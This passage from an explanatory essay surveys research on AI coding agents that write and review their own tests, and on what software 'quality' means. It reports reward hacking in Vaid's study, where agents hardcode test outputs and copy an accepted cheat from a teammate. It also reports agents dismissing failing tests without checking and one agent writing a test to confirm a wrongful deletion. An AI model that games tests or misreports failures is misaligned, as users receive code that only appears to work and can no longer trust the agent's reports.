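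This training raised the precision of the model's tests, meaning the share of accepted patches that are correct, from 26.8% to 41.7% on 270 issues outside the training set. Most of the patches that passed were still wrong. Training that rewarded only correct patches raised precision to 28.5%, which suggests that most of the gain came from rewarding the tests. The typical test had no assertions before the training and 11 after it.

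Artificial faults are also easier to catch than real ones. The trained tests rejected 91% of mutants of familiar kinds but only 74% of the wrong patches that other systems had written for the issue.

Tan and colleagues use mutants without any trusted tests. Their agent writes a test before touching the code, then writes a fix, and the system makes mutants of the fix. Over several rounds, the agent strengthens the test and revises the fix, while the system compares each new test with the previous one. This method resolved 69.4% of issues, 8.0 points more than when the agent wrote the test and fix together without mutants. The stronger tests may sometimes enforce a mistake in the fix, but on these issues they helped more than they hurt.

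### Passing self-tests and failing hidden ones

Most of these experiments involve a single bug, but an agent in a generate-and-review loop builds on its own earlier code, which may contain errors that its tests missed. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents in this situation, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages taken from a real project's history. The agent gets one specification at a time and can write and run any tests it likes. Hidden tests score every stage, but the agent never learns the result and starts the next stage from its existing code.

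| How the stage ended | Stages that passed the hidden tests for new behaviour |
|---|---|
| The agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

The agents' own test results carried very little information. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, the figures were 68.6% after a passing test and 68.1% after a failing one.

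One reason is that agents usually dismissed failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its change or older than it. The agent had checked whether the failure was older, by running the same test on the stage's starting code, in only 23 of those 321. Many of the explanations may still have been right, since 45.2% of stages with a failing last test passed the hidden tests.

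Passing tests were unreliable for a different reason. A check can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong result. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, but only 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had covered every criterion, failed no earlier stage and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the behaviour the agent got wrong. In the other 14, the correct behaviour followed from the code the agent started with. The agents had the information they needed, so an instruction to test more thoroughly might not have helped.

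Some mistakes were as simple as a wrong name. If the specified function is `runAndWait` and the agent names it `runWait`, the agent's own test will use `runWait` and pass. The hidden tests will fail before they check any behaviour. In 18.1% of the failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile, most often because of missing names, wrong types or similar mismatches.

Errors from earlier stages were even harder for the agents to find. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. The agents could often fix a mistake once they knew about it, but their tests rarely rechecked earlier requirements.

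### When self-written tests do help

Two systems got clear gains from tests that the agent wrote. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to fill in 455 missing functions in eight Python projects. The agent writes tests, then the function, and then runs the tests. After each run it may revise the function, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. Its score depends on the projects' own tests, which it can't see. Yu and colleagues compared the full procedure with simpler versions and with mini-SWE-agent.

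| Procedure | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| Write the function once, no tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Reread and revise the function, no tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Write tests first, then revise only the function | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Write tests first, then revise both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

For two of the three models, tests the agent couldn't change helped less than rereading the code, presumably because some of the tests were wrong and the agent had to satisfy them anyway. The large gains came when the agent could also correct its tests.

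Anthropic's rule that agents must not remove or edit tests makes most sense for tests that record what someone has asked for, since an agent shouldn't be able to change those to suit its code. But a test the agent has just written is only its guess at the requirement, and TDD-Agent gains from letting the agent reconsider that guess. Even so, most of the remaining failures were functions that passed the agent's final tests and failed the hidden ones.

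The other system, *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), tries to improve the agent's understanding of the requirement before it writes any tests, because bug reports often leave out important details. One report about Django, a Python web framework, involved compressed files ending in `.Z` but didn't name their encoding. An ordinary agent guessed "Z" and wrote a wrong patch. REAgent first searches the code and writes a structured description of the problem, with headings such as steps to reproduce, expected behaviour and how to confirm the fix. For this issue, the description included the correct file type, and the patch worked.

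REAgent then writes ten test scripts from the description and runs them on the patch. If any fail, another model call checks the description for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities, and the agent revises the description, the patch and the tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and up to four rounds, it resolved 37, 46 and 21 issues out of 100 on three benchmarks. The best of five other methods resolved 28, 35 and 11.

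REAgent's tests were still often wrong. When the model wrote tests without the structured description, only 10% to 16% of them correctly distinguished the buggy code from the official fix. By REAgent's fourth round, 30% to 56% did, depending on the model and benchmark. Even so, replacing the tests with a model's direct judgement of the description lowered the share of resolved issues by 7.7 points on average. With DeepSeek, REAgent cost $1.47 per resolved issue, compared with $1.05 for the strongest rival.

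These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, since their prompts only asked for a test file or forbade one. Tests written from the agent's first reading of an issue will usually reflect that reading. REAgent adds facts from the codebase, and TDD-Agent has the agent reconsider its tests after each run. TDD-Agent also had more to gain from its own tests because it couldn't run the project's existing ones, while the agents Chen and colleagues studied could.

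### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can also understand the requirement and still write code that only satisfies the test, for example by returning the exact value the test expects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this with programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating, and an agent could report the faulty test instead. When agents running GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. When that added sentence was tested directly, 30 of 68 agents cheated with it and 4 of 68 without it. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5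 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. An instruction to continue until every test passes resembles the sentence that increased cheating, so a loop should also let the agent stop and report a faulty test.

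## What a codebase can lose while its tests pass

Even a correct test suite checks only what the program does today. The work needed for the next change depends on how the code is organised, which the tests don't measure. The to-do app had the same date comparison in two files. Suppose one copy selects overdue tasks for the list and the other for a daily reminder email. Both work, so every test passes. Then the owner asks for "today" to follow each user's time zone. An agent that finds only the first copy will fix the list and leave the emails on the server's date. The old email test will still pass because it assumes a single time zone. With one shared function, a single edit would have fixed both. Reducing the work of later changes in this way is the main reason to add a review step to a loop whose tests already pass.

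*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to standard error. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same either way, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there.

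### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks can't detect this kind of loss because they end after one change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code. Its 36 handwritten problems are divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rework it twice.

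Each specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design. At every checkpoint, a new session receives the next specification and the existing code, with no record of earlier conversations. The agent never sees the tests or their results. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models this way, with a prompt that told them only to implement the specification and keep track of dependencies.

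No agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the current checkpoint's tests were counted. Most of these programs therefore had faults in their behaviour as well as their structure, which makes the benchmark an imperfect guide to code whose structure gets worse while the program still works.

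### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues used two scores to measure code structure separately from the tests. One, *structural erosion*, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function, which starts at one and goes up with each `if`, loop or other branch.

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

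erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10)
          / (mass of all functions)
```

Take a version of the to-do app with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `handle_command` | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| `add_task` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `overdue` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only `handle_command` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 60 / 100, or 0.60. In a program this small, minor edits can change the score completely. With two fewer branches, `handle_command` would have a complexity of exactly 10, and erosion would be zero.

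*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as creating a variable that the program uses only once.

```
verbosity = (lines that are duplicated, flagged or both)
            / (all lines of code)
```

If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 30 flagged lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60 / 200, or 0.30.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. Both scores are shares, so growth alone doesn't raise them. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but the last read them by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

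Orlanski and colleagues also applied the scores to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The difference in levels is large, but the two groups contain different kinds of programs. The agents wrote small command-line tools and services, which often have one big function that processes the user's options, while the human projects include web frameworks and scientific libraries. The last row is harder to interpret because each agent step adds a whole feature, while the gap between two sampled commits in a human project could contain anything from a typo fix to months of work.

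The human projects also give a reason to doubt that erosion matters much. Erosion averaged 0.37 in those with more than 10,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100, so low erosion doesn't explain the popular projects' success.

These results come from models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the trend differs by company. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, later ran thirteen newer models on benchmarks including SlopCodeBench and found that maintainability rises with capability. Newer models therefore probably write cleaner code on average, though their code could still get worse with each added feature.

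### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. Each cell below gives the result with the basic prompt, then with this prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
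| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The code was much cleaner from the start, but it still got worse at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4 finished with better scores than it started with. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, affected the scores less. Together the two prompts raised costs by an average of 12.1%. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints, which is a large drop if it isn't due to chance.

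One possible explanation is that the prompt affects how an agent writes new code, while much of the decay comes from adding new features to old functions. A periodic review could reorganise those functions, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't test one.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Researchers define bad code by erosion and verbosity, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may object to other things. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 agent-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches. Even after adjusting for that strictness, METR estimates that the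 maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that pass the tests.

Some of these rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had also missed wrong behaviour. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

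FrontierCode turns maintainers' judgement into a benchmark that can test newer models. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They listed what they would look for in a patch and marked some requirements as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. In the warning task, one blocker requires the patch to send every line of a message through `LOG_WARNING()`. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

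Blockers include ordinary correctness, so these scores don't measure structure alone. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and the results are hard for others to check because it doesn't plan to publish the tasks. The scores are also out of date as a guide to current models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### Whether messy code is harder to change

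People who argue for reviewing structure assume that badly organised code makes later work slower or less reliable. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by correlating measurements of the code at one checkpoint with the agent's results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
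|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next feature will work, and it predicts the feature's cost only slightly better. Changing the complexity cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. Line count predicts cost much better, perhaps because an agent has to read more code before each change. But programs are longest at their last checkpoints, and if the features added then are also the hardest, the higher cost may have little to do with length.

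In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared agent and human code more directly. They took real software issues, deleted the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent reimplement them. They kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the issue. The agent then tried to solve each issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the developers'.

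Patel and colleagues compared four models from 2025 and early 2026 on four benchmarks. Starting from agent code instead of human code lowered the share of issues solved in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and raised it in three. In 454 cases, the model solved the issue from only one of the two starting points, and 64% of the time that was the human code. Each model ran once per issue, so individual results are noisy, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a split that uneven.

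The complexity and length of the starting code didn't help predict which version would lead to a solution, but a change in how the code handled bad input or errors did. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would work were nearly twice as high. Suppose the developers' `add` function raises an error for 30 February, while the agent's version saves the task with no date. No existing test covers an impossible date, so both versions pass. Later the owner wants to import tasks from a file and see a warning for each invalid date. This is easy to add to the developers' version, but the agent's version discards the bad dates before anything can report them.

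Differences like this explain only some of the gap. A model that examined the failures linked about a fifth of them to such a change. But a reviewer who looks only for long functions and duplicated lines would miss this kind of problem, because the agent's `add` could be shorter and simpler than the original.

### Twenty requests in a row

The strongest current models also struggle when they build on their own work for longer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses 280 chains of 20 requests, created from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. After each request, hidden tests check that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the results. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests that still apply.

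| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains complete at the end | Chains in which a request broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

Across all ten models, agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains. This gap could arise even if the code wasn't decaying. With a 5% chance of failure on each of 20 requests, only 36% of chains would finish without a failure, and about 39% did. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired an earlier mistake before the chain ended.

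For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. A language model assigned these causes and nobody checked its labels by hand, so the ranking is approximate. But the regression rates in the last column come from the hidden tests and show how often an agent broke working features without detecting it.

To find out whether poor code was the cause, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code and on the agent's own code, both of which had passed all the hidden tests. The agents' success rate on their own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged one point lower. The gap was much smaller than Patel and colleagues found in most of their comparisons. Newer models may write code that is easier to build on, and the hidden tests may have filtered out some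 of the changes in error handling that caused trouble before.

An unnoticed mistake did far more damage. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of its next requests when none of the earlier requests they built on had failed, 89.4% when one had, and 69.1% when three or more had. Some of this drop occurs because failures tend to come before harder requests. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents those same requests on the developers' code, the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

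Having the tests for earlier requests also mattered more than who wrote the code. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, those tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points, whether the agent or the developers had written the code. Some of that gain may come from the names and conventions the agent sees in the tests, as well as from the regressions they catch.

The agents could also repair some of their mistakes when told about them. When they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one attempt at a repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the message didn't name the failing tests, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested further, one repair attempt with the failing tests named helped about as much as three attempts with only the original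 message.

### When agents do the maintenance

These results support the view that structure matters less when agents maintain the code. If verified agent code is nearly as good a base as human code, a loop may gain more from catching wrong behaviour than from tidying files. A 240-line function is tiring for a person to follow, but a model can read it in seconds. Large rewrites have also become much faster. Bun's move to Rust, for example, took 11 days. A team could therefore leave messy code alone until it causes problems, then have agents replace it.

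Data from real projects give this view some support. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests in public GitHub projects for 90 days. Developers reversed 11.5% of the changes made by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan also found that agent code needed no more follow-up commits per changed line than human code.

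That last measure favours agents that make large changes. Claude Code had about a tenth of the human rate of follow-up commits per line, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long, so the raw number of follow-up commits hardly differed. The data end in July 2025 and cover only code that people had already reviewed and accepted. People may also have given the agents easier tasks. Ninety days is a short time for structural problems to show up.

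The experiments are similarly limited because they mostly involve small programs. A typical chain in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark starts with about 1,200 lines of code, which an agent can read in full before every change. It can't do that with a program as large as Carlini's C compiler. Disorganised code may be one reason new features in the compiler kept breaking old ones, but Carlini didn't measure how much it contributed.

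## Why "quality" names no single goal

When Orlanski and colleagues asked for cleaner code, GPT-5.5's erosion score fell by more than half, but it also passed fewer checkpoints. Whether that code got better depends on which result matters more, and the instruction "review quality and fix" doesn't settle it. This is an open-ended quality instruction, meaning that it names no property, standard or stopping point. The argument that such an instruction gives an agent no definite goal has four premises:

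1. Quality consists of several properties, and improving one can make another worse.
2. How much of each property a program needs depends on its context, meaning the facts about its users, load, risks, lifetime and planned changes.
3. The instruction and the codebase contain only some of those facts.
4. An agent that has to act anyway falls back on habits from its training or on whatever is easy to count.

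If all four are true, the agent's changes will follow its defaults more than the program's needs, and the agent won't be able to tell when it has finished.

### One script with three uses

Take a 60-line script that reads payments from a file and adds them to a database. The central part looks like this:

```
db = sqlite3.connect("payments.db")
with open(sys.argv[1]) as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
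        db.execute("INSERT INTO payments VALUES (?, ?, ?)",
                   (row["date"], row["payee"], int(row["cents"])))
        db.commit()
```

The script imports a well-formed file correctly, and its tests pass. An agent now gets the script with the instruction "review quality and fix". A sound review would depend on which of these is true:

- A developer will run the script once, to move 400 old payments out of a spreadsheet, and will look over the result.
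- A finance team's server runs it every night on a file from the bank, with nobody watching.
- A website runs it on files that anyone on the internet can upload.

| | Used once | Nightly, for finance | Public uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row is malformed | Crash, since the developer is there to see it | Import nothing and alert someone | Reject the file and keep serving other users |
| Error message | Python's own | The row number and its contents | A short reason with no details of the system |
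| The original file | Leave it where it is | Keep it for the auditors | Delete it soon after the import |
| Code worth adding | Probably none | A check for duplicate payments, a log | Limits on file size and number of uploads |

The position of `db.commit()` could hurt the finance team most. The script saves each row as it goes, so if row 300 is malformed, the first 299 payments are already in the database. If someone then corrects the file and runs the script again, those 299 payments go in twice. The developer with the spreadsheet would notice 699 payments where there should be 400, and could empty the table and start again.

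Some of the recommendations are opposites. An auditor may need last year's bank file to trace a payment, but a public website that keeps every upload will fill its disk with strangers' financial data. A detailed error message helps the finance team find the bad row, but it can also help an attacker learn how the website works.

### Nine properties

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 gives the usual list of what software quality includes. The 2023 edition, which India adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides quality into nine characteristics and 40 subcharacteristics. Each of the nine raises a different question about the import script:

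| Characteristic | A question about the script |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Does it import every payment correctly? |
| Performance efficiency | Does it finish soon enough, in the memory available? |
| Compatibility | Can it share the database with other programs? |
| Interaction capability | Can the people who run it understand its messages? |
| Reliability | Does it work every night, and can it recover from a crash? |
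| Security | Who can read or alter the payments? |
| Maintainability | Can its maintainers change it without breaking it? |
| Flexibility | Can it cope with ten times as many payments, or a new server? |
| Safety | Could a failure endanger people, property or the environment? |

The definitions depend on details that someone has to specify. The standard defines performance efficiency as working within "specified time and throughput parameters", and maintainability as how well "the intended maintainers" can modify the product. An agent can measure that the script takes 40 seconds, but it can't tell whether that is too long until someone sets a limit. It also can't judge maintainability without knowing whether the maintainers are accountants, programmers or other agents.

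In practice, the nine characteristics often conflict, though the standard doesn't claim that they do. Flexibility conflicts with maintainability, for example, because each file format the script accepts adds code that somebody has to maintain. Parts of a single characteristic can also conflict. Security includes accountability, which means being able to trace an action to whoever did it, and confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who shouldn't see it. A log that records every payee and amount improves accountability but puts confidentiality at risk.

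The same problem occurs outside software. *Juran on Quality by Design* describes a New York builder who thickened a building's floor slabs, mainly to make it more stable. An engineer who inspected only the slabs would have called them an improvement, but the building ended up about 814 feet high when its permit allowed 803, and the city's planning commission refused to approve it.

Juran, one of the founders of modern quality management, also separates two meanings of quality: better features, which usually cost more, and fewer deficiencies, which usually cost less because less work has to be redone. Baudin (2024) notes in *What is Quality?* that people often credit Juran with defining quality as "fitness for use". But in the book that makes this distinction, Juran mentions the phrase only as one that has "gained some followers", and doubts that any short phrase can cover both meanings. An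 agent told to improve the import script could reasonably add support for Excel files or stop the double payments, and either would count as quality.

Many improvements involve no trade-off. Moving `db.commit()` to after the loop makes the script import either the whole file or nothing, and usually makes it faster. An agent should make such changes without waiting for a specification. But a 60-line script contains only a few of them, and a review loop that continues after making them will trade one property for another, even if nobody intended that.

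### Whose quality, and for how long

Gerald Weinberg defined quality as "value to some person". In *agile and definition of quality* (Weinberg, 2012), an essay adapted from an earlier book, he responds to the definition "quality is meeting requirements" by asking whose requirements they are. Quality means "zero defects" to a surgeon whose work a defect would disturb and "low development cost" to a project manager on a tight budget. More quality for one person can mean less for another, so somebody has to decide whose opinion counts, and Weinberg thinks people usually make that decision emotionally and out of sight.

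Microsoft's *The quality quandary* calls Weinberg's definition only one perspective, and prefers to define quality by a product's tangible attributes and capabilities. On that view, an agent could inspect the script without knowing whose it is, and establish that it has no size limit and saves each row separately. But the paper also describes testing as comparing such attributes with "implicit or explicit guidelines" to inform the managers who make the business decisions, and people have to supply those guidelines and decisions.

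Garvin (1984), in *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?*, found five approaches to defining quality across philosophy, economics, marketing and operations management. UMass Lowell's *Definitions of Quality* has a short gloss for each, and they would lead to quite different reviews of the import script:

| Definition | Gloss | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | Excellence | Is this excellent code? |
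| Product-based | Quantities of product attributes | How many checks, tests and options does it have? |
| User-based | Fitness for intended use | Does it suit the finance team's nightly import? |
| Manufacturing-based | Conformance to specifications | Does it do what the specification requires? |
| Value-based | Quality against price | Is the next improvement worth its cost? |

A test suite fits the manufacturing-based definition well if a specification exists. The product-based definition is also easy to apply, but it gives an agent no point at which to stop, because the agent can always add another check. The user-based and value-based definitions come closest to what an owner usually wants, but they depend on facts about people and money that the script doesn't contain.

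What counts as good code depends as much on the number of future changes as on the users. Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on building financial software. Immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", Cunningham writes, but too much of it makes a program hard to master and slow to change. He compares shipping such code to borrowing money. It speeds up development if the programmers soon repay the debt by rewriting the code, and the interest is the extra time they spend working around it until then.

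Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, works through an example. A new feature would take four days in a well-organised codebase but takes six in a confusing one, and cleaning up the confusion would take five days. The best choice depends on how many similar features are coming:

| Features to come | Leave the code as it is | Clean up first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 days | 9 days |
| 2 | 12 days | 13 days |
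| 3 | 18 days | 17 days |

The code is identical in all three rows, so reading it can't reveal the right choice. The script that the developer uses once will get no more features. The programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison quotes, makes the same point about throwaway programs written by AI: "It's only legacy code if you have to maintain it!"

Coding agents change these numbers. If an agent can do the clean-up in one day, the clean-up and the first feature together take five days, instead of six for the feature alone. That strengthens the case for tidying code that people will keep changing, but not code that nobody will touch again. Fowler also warns that people estimate these times badly, and that teams who neglect structure to save time usually end up slower within weeks. He advises cleaning up gradually, in whatever code the current feature touches, and leaving messy but stable code alone.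 An agent can follow that rule without predicting future changes, but only while working on a feature, so the rule can't guide a separate review pass.

A comment under Weinberg's essay describes a program that was bad by almost any standard but not worth fixing. A Wall Street trading firm needed to price a certain product for about two weeks. The program it used crashed on roughly half its runs, and its author advised simply running it again. Otherwise, it gave the traders the prices they needed. The commenter recalls that nobody at the firm would have called the program high quality or asked the programmer to spend time on it. An agent that saw only the code would almost certainly have started by fixing the crash.

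### Defects that are defects anywhere

Some flaws are simply wrong, not matters of degree. If the import script silently skipped the last row of every file, the developer, the finance team and the website's users would all lose a payment. Such flaws are a good reason to keep looking for bugs without detailed instructions. An agent can write a failing test for the missing row, which turns the defect into a concrete target.

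Even a defect that everyone recognises may not be worth fixing. Weinberg's niece wrote a book in CozyWrite, a word processor that deleted whole passages. Weinberg, a consultant to the company, complained to the project manager, who admitted the bug. It appeared only in book-length files, which perhaps 10 of the 100,000 customers had. Attempts to make such files work had failed, and another attempt would probably introduce a worse bug for hundreds or thousands of people. As a consultant, Weinberg had to agree, but as an uncle he was furious. Everyone in the story agrees that losing text is a defect, but they disagree about whether to risk a repair, which depends on how many people the defect affects and how likely the repair is to cause harm.

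Obsolete code seems like a structural flaw that any reviewer should remove, whatever the program is for. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can remove it. They restored code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects, choosing cases where the old code made at least one test file fail. The resulting 200 tasks averaged 257 obsolete lines across 16 files. The researchers told the agent that the codebase contained remnants of an older version and asked it to remove them while preserving everything else. An attempt succeeded only if the result passed every hidden test.

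The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 23% of the tasks. It deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average, so it usually found much of the old code but missed some or broke something else. On 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed at the start, so Yuan and colleagues could check whether the agents broke anything. In 115 of the 791 runs on these tasks, or about one in seven, a test file that had passed before the agent's changes failed after them. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also got at least one failing test file to pass.

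Two agents that were told to look for obsolete code misjudged what was obsolete. Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone, and the test passed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found an obsolete method for saving an object's state and, instead of removing it, wrote a matching method for restoring the state.

These results don't refute the objection, because obsolete code was a defect in all 200 tasks. But they show that recognising a universal kind of defect can still require knowledge of everything that depends on the code. In RepoClean, that knowledge was in the codebase, but often some of it is elsewhere. Suppose the import script has an option that no other program uses, but someone on the finance team types it by hand at the end of each quarter. The option would look unused to an agent reading the repository.

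### Underspecified, hard and subjective requests

RepoClean also shows why a low success rate doesn't prove that an instruction is vague. Each task had a known solution, deleting the reinserted code, and hidden tests that could confirm the repair, but the agents had trouble finding that solution. They also had little feedback, because Yuan and colleagues hid every test file that had passed on the clean version. In all 154 of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the agent submitted its work rather than running out of time.

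A request can go wrong in different ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| The request is | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Improve the import script" | Facts about who uses it and how |
| Hard | "Remove all the obsolete code" | A more capable agent, or better feedback |
| Subjective | "Choose the clearer of these two function names" | Someone's decision |

You can tell whether a request is underspecified by imagining that the agent has the missing facts. If it learns that the script runs every night on bank files, preventing double payments becomes an obvious priority. The same fact would not help an agent that can't work out which of 16 files contain obsolete code. More facts also wouldn't settle every difference in preference, since two competent programmers who know everything about the script might still prefer different names for a function.

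Yuan and colleagues gave agents a list of the files containing obsolete code, with mixed results. On a 40-task subset, the list raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 15.0% to 27.5% but lowered DeepSeek's from 20.0% to 17.5%, a difference of one task. One would expect such mixed results if finding the right file is only part of the difficulty.

An agent told to "review quality and fix" can face three problems at once. It may not know how people use the program, may be unable to trace what depends on a function, and may have to choose a style when no fact determines which is right. Better models will help with the tracing, but they will help with understanding how people use the program only if that information is available to them.

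### What an agent can work out for itself

An agent can often find evidence of how the script is used. A repository may contain a schedule that starts the import script at 2 a.m., a commit message that reads "one-off import, delete after migration", or a web page with an upload button. Any of these would rule out two of the three uses. The project's history also shows which files people change often, which an agent would need to know to follow Fowler's advice. A capable model that reads all this before making a change will do much better than one that reads only the script.

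RepoClean can't show how well agents do this, because Yuan and colleagues removed each project's history so that agents couldn't look up the answer. But agents would probably still miss some of the context. The schedule may be on a server that the agent can't see, so the script may run every night even if nothing in the repository calls for it. A note saying "delete after migration" may be three years old, and the finance team may have come to rely on the script since then. Plans are even harder to discover. If the bank will replace its files with a different system next month, it's best to leave the nightly script alone, but the plan may be recorded only in someone's email.

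An agent can also infer all the facts correctly and still have to choose between people who want different things. The auditors want the company to keep every bank file for years, and the person responsible for privacy wants it to delete them. ISO/IEC 25010 lists such needs as questions for each group, such as how secure the system needs to be when a user performs a task, or after maintenance. Its table leaves these questions unanswered because the answers differ for each product. The standard recommends defining quality requirements from these perspectives before developing or buying the software.

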